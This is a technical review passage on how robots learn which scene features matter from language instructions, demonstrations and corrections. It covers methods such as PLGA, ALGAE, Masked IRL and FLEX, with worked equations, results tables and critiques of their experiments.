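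*Mask World Model* (2026) needs masks only during training, to outline and name the objects in an image. The system learns to predict how the masks will change as the robot acts, and the policy uses the features that produce those predictions. After training, the system takes ordinary camera images, so it doesn't need a separate program to make masks first.

*TransMASK* (2026) doesn't require anyone to name features. It learns to hide the parts of the robot's input that vary without changing the demonstrator's actions. This could find irrelevant features that nobody thought to put into words, but it needs demonstrations in which those features vary, unlike the ten demonstrations with the red mug.

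## Inferring the features an instruction leaves out

Suppose two people each tell a robot to throw away a can, and a drill is on the floor between the robot and the bin. One wants the robot to walk around the drill to avoid breaking it, while the other doesn't mind if the robot steps over it. Language-guided abstraction (LGA) chooses features from the instruction alone, so it would produce the same mask for both people. The mask would show the can and the bin but hide the drill, so a policy trained on it could not learn to walk around the drill.

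In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for the missing preference in the person's demonstrations. Their method, PLGA, uses a change in the person's behaviour as a sign that something the instruction doesn't mention matters to them.

### A detour that the instruction can't explain

PLGA searches for two demonstrations of the same instruction that differ even though LGA gives both scenes the same mask. For example, the careful owner might walk the robot straight to the bin when a shirt is on the floor but take a detour when a drill is there. The can and the bin are in the same places, so the masks are identical and can't explain the detour. The test has two conditions:

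$$\lVert \tau - \tau' \rVert_2^2 > \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{f}(s, \ell) = \hat{f}(s', \ell)$$

Here $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the two demonstrations, $s$ and $s'$ are their starting scenes, $\ell$ is the instruction and $\hat{f}$ produces the mask. Two demonstrations count as different behaviour when their difference exceeds the threshold $\kappa$, which the researchers set at 0.2.

When a pair passes the test, PLGA continues as follows:

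1. Software lists the features that both scenes contain and those that only one contains.
2. GPT-4 receives these lists and the information that the person took a different route. It proposes preferences that could explain the change and gives each a confidence score. The scores add up to 1.
3. If the scores clearly favour one preference, the system adopts it. Otherwise it asks the person to describe their preference.
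4. GPT-4 chooses the relevant features again, this time with the preference as well as the instruction, and the policy trains on the new masks.

The system measures the uncertainty in GPT-4's scores by their entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the score of preference $i$. Entropy is zero when one preference has all the probability and rises as the scores become more even. If the entropy is 1.0 or higher, the system asks the person.

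Suppose GPT-4 gives "avoid electronics" a score of 0.6, "avoid tools" 0.3 and "keep the floor clear" 0.1. The entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms, so the robot adopts "avoid electronics" without asking, but it is 1.30 with base-2 logarithms, so the robot asks. Peng and colleagues don't specify the base. With natural logarithms, even two equally likely preferences have an entropy of only 0.69, so the robot would pick one without asking.

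"Avoid electronics" and "avoid tools" both explain the detour around the drill, but the choice between them matters when the robot encounters a laptop. Only "avoid electronics" adds the laptop to the mask, so it stays hidden under "avoid tools".

GPT-4 is told that the route changed but not how, so it can't determine whether the person kept well away from the drill or went over to pick it up. Once the drill is in the mask, the policy can still learn from the demonstrations whether to approach or avoid it, but GPT-4 has less evidence for choosing among its explanations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. People also vary their movements for no particular reason, and a large enough variation would lead GPT-4 to look for a preference that doesn't exist.

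### Nine preferences that most people share

The researchers tested PLGA in the VIMA simulator on picking up an object, placing an object and sweeping one object into another. Each task had three preferences that the instruction never mentioned. For example, a tomato had to be ripe, a surface had to be stable, and the sweeping arm had to avoid hot objects such as a stove.

For each preference, an automatic demonstrator gave 20 demonstrations, half with the relevant feature in the scene and half without it. The demonstrations covered only some of the objects and colours that the preference applied to. The researchers then tested each policy in five scenes drawn from the full range.

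PLGA's policies tended to succeed more often than policies trained with LGA or ordinary behaviour cloning, but the advantage was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. With five test scenes, one extra success raises a policy's score by 20 percentage points, so the other results are hard to interpret. Nine tests at the 5% level would produce about half a false positive on average, so the four significant results are unlikely to all be luck.

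It is less clear that the change in behaviour produced the advantage. Most people want a robot to avoid a hot stove, and GPT-4 might have suggested this without any demonstrations. The researchers did not test a version that asked GPT-4 to infer likely preferences from the instruction alone.

### Twelve people describe what they want

GPT-4 can't infer someone's favourite food, so PLGA should query the user in such cases. The researchers set up three tasks of this kind, involving a favourite food, a preferred dish and a particular type of object to avoid. GPT-4's scores were significantly more even on these tasks than on the earlier nine (p = .005). The researchers chose the threshold of 1.0 after comparing the two groups of tasks, so these 12 tasks can't show whether it would work on others.

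Twelve people aged 18 to 29 then read six short scenarios, such as having guests over for dinner. In one condition, they described their preferences in ordinary language for PLGA, and in another they edited GPT-4's list of relevant features, as in the interactive version of LGA. They found describing a preference significantly less demanding, mentally and physically, than editing the list, and felt less rushed and frustrated. Their ratings of performance did not differ significantly (p = .14).

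Policies trained on the participants' descriptions succeeded more often than policies trained without asking them. The strongest alternative was LGA, which ignores hidden preferences. On these tasks, letting GPT-4 guess the preference was no better than leaving it out, which supports asking people.

However, the researchers used each participant's edited feature list as the correct answer. The result shows that a participant's description and list led to similar features, but both could be wrong in the same way. GPT-4 suggested the initial lists and also turned the descriptions into features, which could have made the two agree more closely.

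The participants stated their preferences but did not demonstrate the tasks, so the study tested PLGA's question to the user, not its ability to detect a preference from how ordinary people behave. Peng and colleagues also left open what the best question would be. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this with a robot that first works out which features the demonstrations left unclear. The robot then asks the user to choose between movements that differ in those features and tells the user what to look for.

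### From a drill to a laptop

In the LGA tests on Spot, a four-legged robot, a person steered the robot according to preferences the researchers had chosen. In one task, the robot walked straight to the bin past a shirt but went around a drill. The researchers then tried a laptop and a pair of trousers, which had not appeared in the demonstrations, and the robot learned to avoid the laptop. In the second task, it had to use a recycling bin if there was one and an ordinary bin if not. The demonstrations used a drinks can, and the test used a water bottle.

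The researchers say the robot completed both tasks consistently, but they give no success rates or trial counts. The laptop result still illustrates well what the language model contributes, because nothing in the images connects a drill with a laptop, and a policy trained only on the demonstrations would have little reason to treat them alike.

### Comparing the person's route with the robot's

A later method, ALGAE, uses the information about movement that PLGA discards (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*). It gives a language model the person's demonstration and the best trajectory under the robot's current reward function. The model identifies one feature that explains the difference between them and writes code to calculate that feature. The robot then fits weights to its features, including the new one, and plans a new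 trajectory. If this trajectory still differs from the demonstration, the robot repeats the comparison.

The experiments include the kind of comparison that the PLGA study lacked. One baseline asked the language model to suggest features from the task description and scene alone, then learned their weights from the demonstrations. In a simulator, an arm carried coffee while respecting one hidden preference. These are the scores after the researchers moved the relevant object, where 0 is the worst possible trajectory and 1 the best:

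| Hidden preference | ALGAE | Features suggested without a comparison | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Comparing trajectories helped a lot with the laptop but barely helped with the person. The averages come from three runs of five test scenes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers also used the true features to decide when the robot's trajectory was close enough to the demonstration to stop, an advantage ALGAE would lack in someone's home.

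### Clarifying "stay away"

Masked IRL, which Hwang and colleagues published in November 2025, applies a similar comparison to vague instructions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means learning a reward function from demonstrations. If someone says "stay away" while guiding a robot arm past a laptop, a table and a person, the words don't identify what to avoid. The distances in the demonstration don't either, since the arm may have passed half a metre from the laptop only because the laptop was that far from the direct route.

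The system therefore calculates the shortest path between the same start and end points. If that path passes much closer to the laptop than the detour does, but no closer to the table or the person, the detour was probably meant to avoid the laptop. GPT-5 receives the instruction and both trajectories and returns one or two clarified instructions, such as "stay away from the laptop".

GPT-4o then marks each of the 19 numbers in the robot's description of the scene as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). Twelve of the numbers describe the gripper's position and rotation, three give the person's position, three give the laptop's and one gives the table's height. For "stay away from the table", only the heights of the gripper and the table should matter, so the mask should have two 1s and seventeen 0s.

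The researchers tested the clarification step on six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. They removed either the object from each instruction, leaving, for example, "stay close", or the relation, leaving, for example, "table". GPT-5's answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Random guessing among three objects or two relations would be right about 42% of the time if both kinds of incomplete instruction were equally common. They then trained the reward models on the most accurate of five rounds of answers, which they could identify only because they knew the correct answers.

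Clarification made the masks more accurate overall, but not in every respect:

| Instruction | Numbers marked relevant that really were | Relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

When the instruction was vague, GPT-4o probably marked several objects to avoid missing the right one. A clarified instruction rules out most of them, but if GPT-5 has named the wrong object, the mask can omit the right one.

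Ordinary requests may be harder to clarify than these. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks only for a result, such as objects sorted by colour. It also describes the instructions in robot training data as much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary speech.

### The combined loss

The reward model is a neural network that scores each state given the instruction. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

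$$J(\theta) = L_{\text{IRL}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}(\theta)$$

$$L_{\text{IRL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(\tau, \ell)} \log \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau \mid \ell))}{\int \exp(R_\theta(\bar{\tau} \mid \ell))\, d\bar{\tau}}$$

- $\theta$ is the set of parameters in the reward model.
- $R_\theta(\tau \mid \ell)$ is the total reward of demonstration $\tau$ given instruction $\ell$.
- The integral covers every possible trajectory $\bar{\tau}$. The researchers estimate it from a sample.
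- $L_{\text{mask}}$ is the masking loss, the penalty described earlier for rewards that change with irrelevant numbers.
- $\lambda$ sets the importance of the masking loss.

The first loss is small when the demonstrations score well compared with the alternatives. It assumes that people are noisily rational, as in the weighted-sum rewards described earlier.

Suppose the instruction is "stay away from the laptop" and the mask marks the table's height as irrelevant. Two states differ only in that height, but the reward model scores them 0.8 and 0.5. The masking loss for this pair is

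$$(1 - 0) \times |0.5 - 0.8| = 0.3$$

In simulation the researchers set $\lambda$ to 10, so the pair would add 3 to the combined loss. On the real robot they set it to 1, so the pair would add 0.3. If the states differed in the laptop's position instead, the mask value would be 1 and the penalty would be (1 − 1) × 0.3 = 0.

Training can remove the penalty by giving both states the same score, whether that is 0.8, 0.5 or something in between. A reward model that scored every state the same would also have no masking loss, but it would fit the demonstrations badly.

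The value of $\lambda$ sets how much the second loss counts relative to the first. Suppose the first loss is 2.0 if the model relies on the table's height and 2.4 if it ignores it, perhaps because the table happened to be low in most of the demonstrations. Suppose also that the second loss is 0.3 if the model relies on the height and 0 if it ignores it. With $\lambda = 10$, the totals are 5.0 and 2.4, so training favours ignoring the height. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 2.3 and 2.4, so training favours relying on it.

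### How much data the mask saves

The simulated experiments used five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. For each feature, a simulated person could want more, want less or not care, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences after excluding the person who cares about none of them. The researchers trained the reward models on 40 preferences, then trained them briefly on 30 new ones and tested them on those 30.

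Their main measure was the win rate, which is how often the learned reward picks the better of two trajectories. Guessing would give 50%. They compared Masked IRL with two alternatives:

- **Language-conditioned reward learning** gives the model the instruction but no mask.
- **Explicit masking** sets every irrelevant number to zero.

Hwang and colleagues report that Masked IRL needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than language-conditioned learning. Explicit masking needed at most 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL, so most of the reduction comes from having a mask at all.

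The benefit also depends on how many features are irrelevant. In *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, an earlier version of the work, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu trained a separate reward model for each preference. The masking loss helped most when only one of the five features mattered, and the gain shrank as that number rose to five.

Vague instructions remained difficult. In that earlier version, the win rate was 63.1% when the system had to clarify an instruction from a single demonstration. In the later experiments, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than language-conditioned learning with vague instructions. That difference reflects both the mask and the clarification, though clarification also helped each method separately.

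### Tests on a real arm

For the real-robot tests, two experts guided a Franka arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then used the learned rewards to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories for preferences not in the training data. They measured regret, the difference in true reward between the chosen trajectory and the best one available. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than that of language-conditioned learning when a language model made the masks, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks.

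Masked IRL's rewards also changed less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant numbers. This confirms that the masking loss worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence of better behaviour than the lower regret is, because the loss trains the model to pass almost exactly this test.

MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes the arm handing someone a bag of crisps while staying away from the person and the table. It gives the training set as 50 demonstrations, probably a confusion with the 50 preferences. The experts were following assigned preferences, so these tests don't show how well the method would infer what an ordinary user wants. The robot also received the positions of the laptop and the person as numbers, though MIT AeroAstro reports that the researchers plan to add cameras.

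### Discarding a feature or penalizing its use

Explicit masking and Masked IRL both outperformed language-conditioned learning when the masks were perfect. With masks from a language model, explicit masking performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations increased. Hwang and colleagues suggest that these masks removed numbers the model needed. Masked IRL used equally imperfect masks and still did at least as well as language-conditioned learning.

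A penalty lets the robot recover from a wrong mask only if using the masked feature lowers the first loss by more than the penalty. Suppose the language model marks the laptop as irrelevant when the person cares about it, and relying on the laptop's position adds a penalty of 3. If using the position lowers the first loss from 8 to 2, the total falls from 8 to 5, and the model learns the preference despite the mask. If it lowers the first loss only from 4 to 2, the total rises from 4 to 5, and training favours ignoring the laptop. A very large $\lambda$ would have nearly the same effect as deleting the number for the laptop's position.

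If the language model wrongly marks a number as relevant, explicit masking leaves the number in place and Masked IRL doesn't penalize its use, so neither method protects against the mistake. This was the more common mistake with clear instructions. GPT-4o marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of its marks were wrong.

Explicit masking guarantees that a deleted number cannot affect the reward, because the number is always zero. The masking loss can't guarantee this because it only tests increases of between 0 and 1, starting from states in the demonstrations, so a larger change could still affect the reward. But explicit masking needs a mask for every new instruction the robot receives, whereas Masked IRL uses masks only during training.

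Machine-learning researchers faced the same choice before language models could make the masks. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) penalized a model's sensitivity to chosen inputs and found that the model could then learn rules that generalize, even from ambiguous data. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) also keeps misleading features but discourages the model from using them. Both penalize the gradient, which measures how quickly the prediction changes with each input, whereas Masked IRL adds noise to inputs and measures the resulting change directly. In *Contextual Reliability* (2023), the relevant features vary with the context, and an expert marks them for a small fraction of the training data. Masked IRL uses a language model instead of an expert to identify the relevant features.

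PLGA still discards whatever its mask leaves out, and it was not designed to revise a preference after further experience. If it inferred that the careful owner wanted to avoid tools, the mask would keep hiding laptops from the policy.

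## Editing a robot's feature set with language corrections

FLEX, a method published in 2026, lets the owner correct the robot's features after the robot has inferred the wrong preference, which PLGA does not allow. When the owner sees the robot go wrong, they describe the problem in ordinary words, and a language model then edits the list of features in the robot's reward function.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* divides representation misalignment into three faults and gives an edit for each:

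| Fault | Example | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: a relevant feature is missing | The robot ignores the laptop | Add |
| Over-specified: an irrelevant feature is present | The robot steers by a wooden bowl | Mask |
| Wrongly abstracted: a feature has the wrong scope | The robot avoids laptops but not phones | Generalize |

### "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee and has two features, its distance to the goal and its distance to a wooden bowl. It passes over a laptop, and the owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o receives a description of the scene, the original instruction, all earlier corrections, the new one and the current features. FLEX then makes its edits in this order:

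1. **Add.** One query asks whether the current features already cover the correction. They don't, so GPT-4o proposes a single new feature, the distance to the laptop. A second query asks for code to calculate it.
2. **Generalize.** GPT-4o explains the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences, for example that spilled liquid damages electronics. Another query goes through the features and asks which of them this purpose would widen. The distance to the laptop becomes the distance to electronic objects, and GPT-4o writes new code for it.
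3. **Mask.** A separate query for each feature asks whether it belongs to the minimal set that the reward needs. GPT-4o should answer 1 for the goal, 1 for electronic objects and 0 for the bowl.

The order matters because each edit works on the results of the one before. If generalizing came first, there would be no laptop feature to generalize yet. If masking came before generalizing, a robot that already tracked the distance to a phone might lose that feature, since the owner mentioned only a laptop. Generalizing before masking turns the phone feature into one about electronics, which is worth keeping. The researchers say other orders would need repeated passes to reach a consistent set.

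After the edits, the robot fits new weights to demonstrations and plans a new trajectory. It needs the demonstrations because a feature for the distance to electronics doesn't determine whether the robot should approach or avoid them. The correction "Go near the laptop" could produce the same feature as a correction to stay away from it.

### Which features matter, but not how much

The researchers assume that the person compares the robot's trajectory with one they have in mind and comments on the difference. Both trajectories depend on features and weights, so the comment could reveal something about either. FLEX uses it only for the features:

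$$P(\Phi^* \mid \Phi^k, \ell^k) \propto P(\ell^k \mid \Phi^*, \Phi^k)\,P(\Phi^* \mid \Phi^k)$$

Here $\Phi^k$ is the robot's feature set when it receives correction $\ell^k$, and $\Phi^*$ is the person's. The last term is the prior, the probability of each possible $\Phi^*$ before the person speaks. The researchers use a uniform prior, so the best feature set is the one that makes the person's words most likely.

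A correction often fits two feature sets equally well. Suppose the laptop is the only device on the table. A person who cares about all electronics and a person who cares only about laptops might each have a 30% chance of saying "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" With a uniform prior, each explanation then has a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 50%. FLEX prompts GPT-4o for the edited set directly instead of calculating these probabilities. GPT-4o's common sense then breaks the tie, in effect acting as a non-uniform prior.

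The researchers acknowledge a drawback of ignoring weights. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature, so FLEX adds no new feature, and the word "further" doesn't change the weight.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, provide a test of how much information this discards. Their robot has a fixed list of features and learns when a person nudges it and speaks at the same time. A language model identifies the features the person is talking about, estimates how far each weight should move and gives its confidence in that estimate. The new weight for feature $i$ is

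$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

- $\theta_i$ is the old weight.
- $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the nudge changed the feature.
- $\mu_i$ is the change in weight that the language model infers from the words.
- $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the language model is confident.
- $\Lambda_i$ is small when the words concern this feature and large when they don't.

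Suppose the nudge changed the feature by 0.5, the model predicts from the words that the feature's weight should rise by 2, and $\Lambda_i$ is 1. If the model's uncertainty is low ($\sigma_i^2 = 0.1$), the weight rises by 1.86, close to the predicted 2. If its uncertainty is high ($\sigma_i^2 = 10$), the weight rises by 0.64, and most of that comes from the nudge.

One of their comparisons used the words only to select features, as FLEX does. These are the errors in the relative weights, where lower is better:

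| Information used | Simulated arm | Driving past a cone and a puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge alone | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| Nudge, with words to select features | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| Nudge, with words to select features and change weights | 0.044 | 0.076 |

Selecting features helped in the driving task but barely helped with the arm, so the words contained a good deal of information about weights. But the comparison used simulated people. FLEX also learns from whole demonstrations, which usually reveal more about weights than a nudge does, so it probably loses less by ignoring what the words reveal about weights. Its experiments don't measure this loss.

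### ALGAE and the trouble with only adding

FLEX builds on ALGAE, a 2024 method that compares a person's demonstration with the robot's best trajectory and adds a feature to explain the difference. ALGAE works well when the only fault is a missing feature. Peng and colleagues report that it scored 0.99 to 1.00, on a scale from the worst path to the best, in three small grid worlds where a robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or reach water. Features that a language model suggested without the comparison scored 0.77 to 0.90. When two features were missing, ALGAE found them over successive rounds. On the Spot robot, it also outperformed reward functions written by a language model. In one Spot task, ALGAE learned from three demonstrations to raise the robot's hand to the right height above a plant pot before watering.

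Peng and colleagues added features one at a time to avoid irrelevant ones, which were common when the language model suggested a whole list at once. But ALGAE shows the language model the known features and prompts it for a different one, without offering "no new feature" as an answer, and it never removes features. In the 2024 simulations, a check against the true features ended the process. Without that check, each new round is likely to add a feature whether or not the robot needs one.

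Even a redundant feature can do harm. Suppose the robot penalizes closeness to the laptop and, separately, closeness to electronics. If the laptop is the only device in the demonstrations, the two features always have the same value, so the demonstrations determine only the sum of their penalty weights. If that sum is 6, training might give each feature a weight of 3. When a phone replaces the laptop, only the electronics feature applies, and the robot avoids the phone half as strongly as it should.

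### Seven kinds of mistake in a grid world

The main measure in the FLEX experiments is normalized reward:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

$R$ is the true reward of the robot's trajectory, and the other two terms are the true rewards of the best and worst trajectories in the same scene. If the true rewards are −2 for the best trajectory, −12 for the worst and −4 for the robot's, the normalized reward is (−4 + 12) / (−2 + 12) = 0.8. Random trajectories score above zero; in ALGAE's smaller but similar grid worlds, they scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

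The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid. In the kitchen version, the robot had to avoid hot appliances (a stove and a kettle) but could ignore a fridge. In the other version, it had to avoid a swamp and lava but could ignore a meadow. Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three edits. The kitchen correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove."

They compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods. "Mask only" starts with an exhaustive list of features and removes the irrelevant ones. "Single query" asks GPT-4o for the whole updated list at once. The table shows average normalized reward, with standard errors of at most 0.06:

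| Edits needed | ALGAE | Mask only | Single query | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add, generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add, mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask, generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Simpler methods did about as well as FLEX in three of the seven scenarios. ALGAE matched it when the robot only had to add a feature, masking matched it when the robot only had to remove one, and the single query came within 0.01 of it when the robot had to do both. FLEX's clearest advantage is in the four scenarios that require generalizing, where no other method scored above 0.83.

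Some of the other scores are hard to explain. The method that starts with every feature and removes the irrelevant ones scored 0.43 when the task was to add the stove and mask the fridge, although it should do well there. A random path would probably have scored higher. The same method scored 0.83 when the task also required generalizing. The single query did worst on adding one feature, which looks like the easiest task.

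The researchers conclude that all three edits are necessary, but they chose scenarios that require each of them. They also didn't test FLEX with one edit switched off. A version that could add and generalize but not mask would show how much masking contributes. ALGAE and the single query use different prompts from FLEX, so the gaps in the table reflect more than the number of edits. ALGAE's score of 0.95 in the mask scenario suggests that an unneeded feature can be almost harmless when the demonstrations are good enough to give it a small weight.

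Three of the published scenarios have the same correction and the same starting features, the distances to the goal and the fridge, but different expected edits. FLEX should add and generalize in one, add and mask in another, and do all three in the third. GPT-4o could not distinguish these scenarios from the correction and features alone, so either the scenes contained different objects or the published list has a mistake.

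### Five corrections in a row

A robot in someone's home would receive many corrections, so the researchers also tested sequences of five on a simulated Franka arm. The robot kept its edited features from one stage to the next while the objects around it changed. In the coffee task, the person wanted to protect all electronics:

| Objects | Example of a correction | Edit it calls for |
|---|---|---|
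| Bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl, by mistake |
| Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
| Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Mask the bowl |
| Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| Phone | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Generalize to electronics |

In the fourth stage, a robot that tracks only the laptop also avoids the phone, because they are in the same place. The owner sees nothing wrong, since the missing phone feature affects the robot's behavior only once someone takes the laptop away.

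In two similar sequences, the arm carried a lit candle near paper products or a bowling ball near fragile tableware. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept scoring highly on earlier and later stages. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features built up.

This speed suggests that FLEX usually widened "laptop" to "electronics" as soon as the person mentioned the laptop, without waiting for the phone. That guess was right in these sequences because the person always had the broader preference. But if an owner worried about a laptop and didn't mind cups next to an old calculator, the robot would make unwanted detours around the calculator. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX works for widely shared preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

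### Twelve people's corrections

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience with robots, then typed their own corrections for the same three tasks. Each person used FLEX on one task, ALGAE on another and the masking method on the third, and gave five corrections per method. They watched the robot in simulation because some of the methods produced erratic arm movements.

Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance (p = .035), on understanding what they wanted (p = .006) and on avoiding unintended changes (p = .047). Between FLEX and the masking method, only the difference in understanding was significant (p = .031). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could be due to chance.

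The comparison with ALGAE may be unfair. The researchers say their ALGAE baseline uses the person's corrections, but they also say its prompts exactly follow the original ones, which have no place for a correction. If so, ALGAE never received what the participants typed, which would explain its low rating for understanding them.

The task was also easier than correcting a robot at home. The researchers assigned the preferences and showed each participant the ideal trajectory next to the robot's own, whereas an owner has only a rough idea of what the robot should have done. The participants didn't have to give demonstrations either. In another test, the researchers combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical Franka arm, and FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the sequence. The study is good evidence that FLEX can interpret untrained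 people's wording, but nobody corrected a physical robot and watched it improve.

### Masking a feature that the robot needs later

The researchers measured how often each edit went wrong when they ran it alone in the grid-world scenarios:

| Edit | Errors in 105 trials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 9 | 8.6% |
| Generalize | 6 | 5.7% |
| Mask | 4 | 3.8% |

If mistakes in the three edits were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one mistake. FLEX still scored nearly perfectly, so many of these mistakes probably did little harm in the grid worlds.

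For masking, a 3.8% error rate per correction means about an 18% chance of at least one mistake in five corrections. This rate doesn't distinguish between keeping the fridge, which leaves in an unnecessary feature, and deleting the stove, which could make the robot burn itself. It also covers only what the robot needed immediately after one correction. In the longer sequences, the person asked the robot to ignore the bowl, which never mattered again, so none of the experiments shows how often masking removes a feature that the robot will need later.

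GPT-4o receives the earlier corrections, so it should keep any feature the owner has mentioned. It is more likely to drop a feature that has always worked. Suppose the robot came from the factory with a feature for keeping the cup upright, and nobody has ever complained about a tilted cup. When the owner says "Don't knock over the vase", GPT-4o has to infer, without any support from the history, that a minimal set should still include that feature. It probably will for a full cup of coffee, but perhaps not for something less obvious. Vague corrections may increase the risk, since vague instructions also led GPT-4o to miss some relevant numbers in Hwang and colleagues' experiments.

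A feature that is too broad could cause another kind of loss, because FLEX cannot narrow it. Suppose the robot avoids all electronics and the owner says, "Only the laptop matters." In the adding step, GPT-4o may decide that the electronics feature already covers the laptop and propose nothing. In the masking step, GPT-4o may then delete the electronics feature, because the prompt includes a warning against features that treat several objects alike when only one is relevant. The robot would then have no feature that leads it to avoid the laptop.

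The owner can restore a lost feature with another correction. This is acceptable when the loss only causes a detour, but in the laptop case the owner may not discover the loss until there is a spill.

### The labels on the objects

All the FLEX experiments used GPT-4o, so they don't show how much the results depend on it. A weaker model would probably make more mistakes at every step, while a stronger one might reliably produce the whole list in a single query, which would remove much of the reason for separate edits. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison would be worth repeating with a newer model.

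The generalizing step is the most sensitive to the language model, because there is often no single correct level of generality. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) developed the idea behind this step in *GIFT*, where a robot learns from a demonstration of someone packing a paintbrush and GPT-4o infers the person's purpose. Modelling clay belongs in the bag too if the purpose is to pack art supplies, but not if it is to set aside painting supplies. In simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, using the inferred purpose predicted people's preferences better than matching objects by appearance or name. It beat the next best method by about 20% for packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% for two simpler tasks. But Amin and colleagues matched each object ten times and took the most common answer, and they warn that language models vary unpredictably in how general a purpose they infer.

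FLEX makes this choice easier by limiting GPT-4o to properties in a prepared description of the scene. In the coffee task, the laptop is labelled "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". Only the last three are broader than the laptop itself, and "electronic" is the right answer. The kitchen is a little harder, because "appliance" would cover the stove and kettle but also the fridge, while "heat source" covers only the hot objects. In a real kitchen, software would have to produce the labels from camera images. If it failed to label the phone "electronic", the robot would still carry coffee over it, even with the right feature.

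In the example code that FLEX gives GPT-4o for the arm, a distance feature is averaged over all matching objects. If a laptop is the only device on the table, moving too close to it has its full effect on the reward, but adding three other devices at the far end reduces that effect to a quarter. A robot could therefore be less careful around each device when its owner has more electronics to protect.

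## Robots that ask about a feature, and people who move objects

FLEX depends on an owner who notices a mistake and describes it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) introduces Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), in which the robot looks for gaps in its own training and asks about them. It searches for features that vary widely between demonstrations.

Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. They keep the cup upright every time, but the arm passes the laptop at a different distance in each demonstration. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy keeping the cup level to control the distance. The demonstrations look the same either way, and ordinary reward learning would treat the laptop as irrelevant.

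### Caring about a feature and attending to it

The noisily rational model described earlier has a single number for how carefully a person chooses. ASQ gives each feature its own number:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

- $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$ in trajectory $\tau$.
- $\theta_i$ is the feature's weight in the reward, or how much the person cares about it.
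- $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to the feature while demonstrating. It is never negative.

The demonstrations depend only on the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$. This product is zero both for a person who cares about the laptop (a weight of 2) but pays it no attention (0), and for a person who watches the laptop closely (1) but doesn't care about it (0). Either way, the distance to the laptop has no effect on which trajectory the person is likely to choose, so we could not tell the two people apart even with a thousand demonstrations.

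### From varying distances to a question

Suppose the robot has four demonstrations:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop (cm) | 10 | 35 | 60 | 20 | 473 |
| Tilt of the cup (degrees) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

The average distance is 31.25 cm. The squared differences from this average add up to 1,418.75, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of runs) gives about 473.

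The variances of the laptop distance (473) and the cup's tilt (0.33) have different units, so comparing them doesn't show that the person neglected the laptop. If the distance is measured in metres, its variance is only 0.047, which is smaller than that of the tilt. Features also differ in how much they vary when nobody controls them. An arm that has to reach goals all over the table will pass the laptop at many distances, while a cup may stay fairly level even if the person ignores it.

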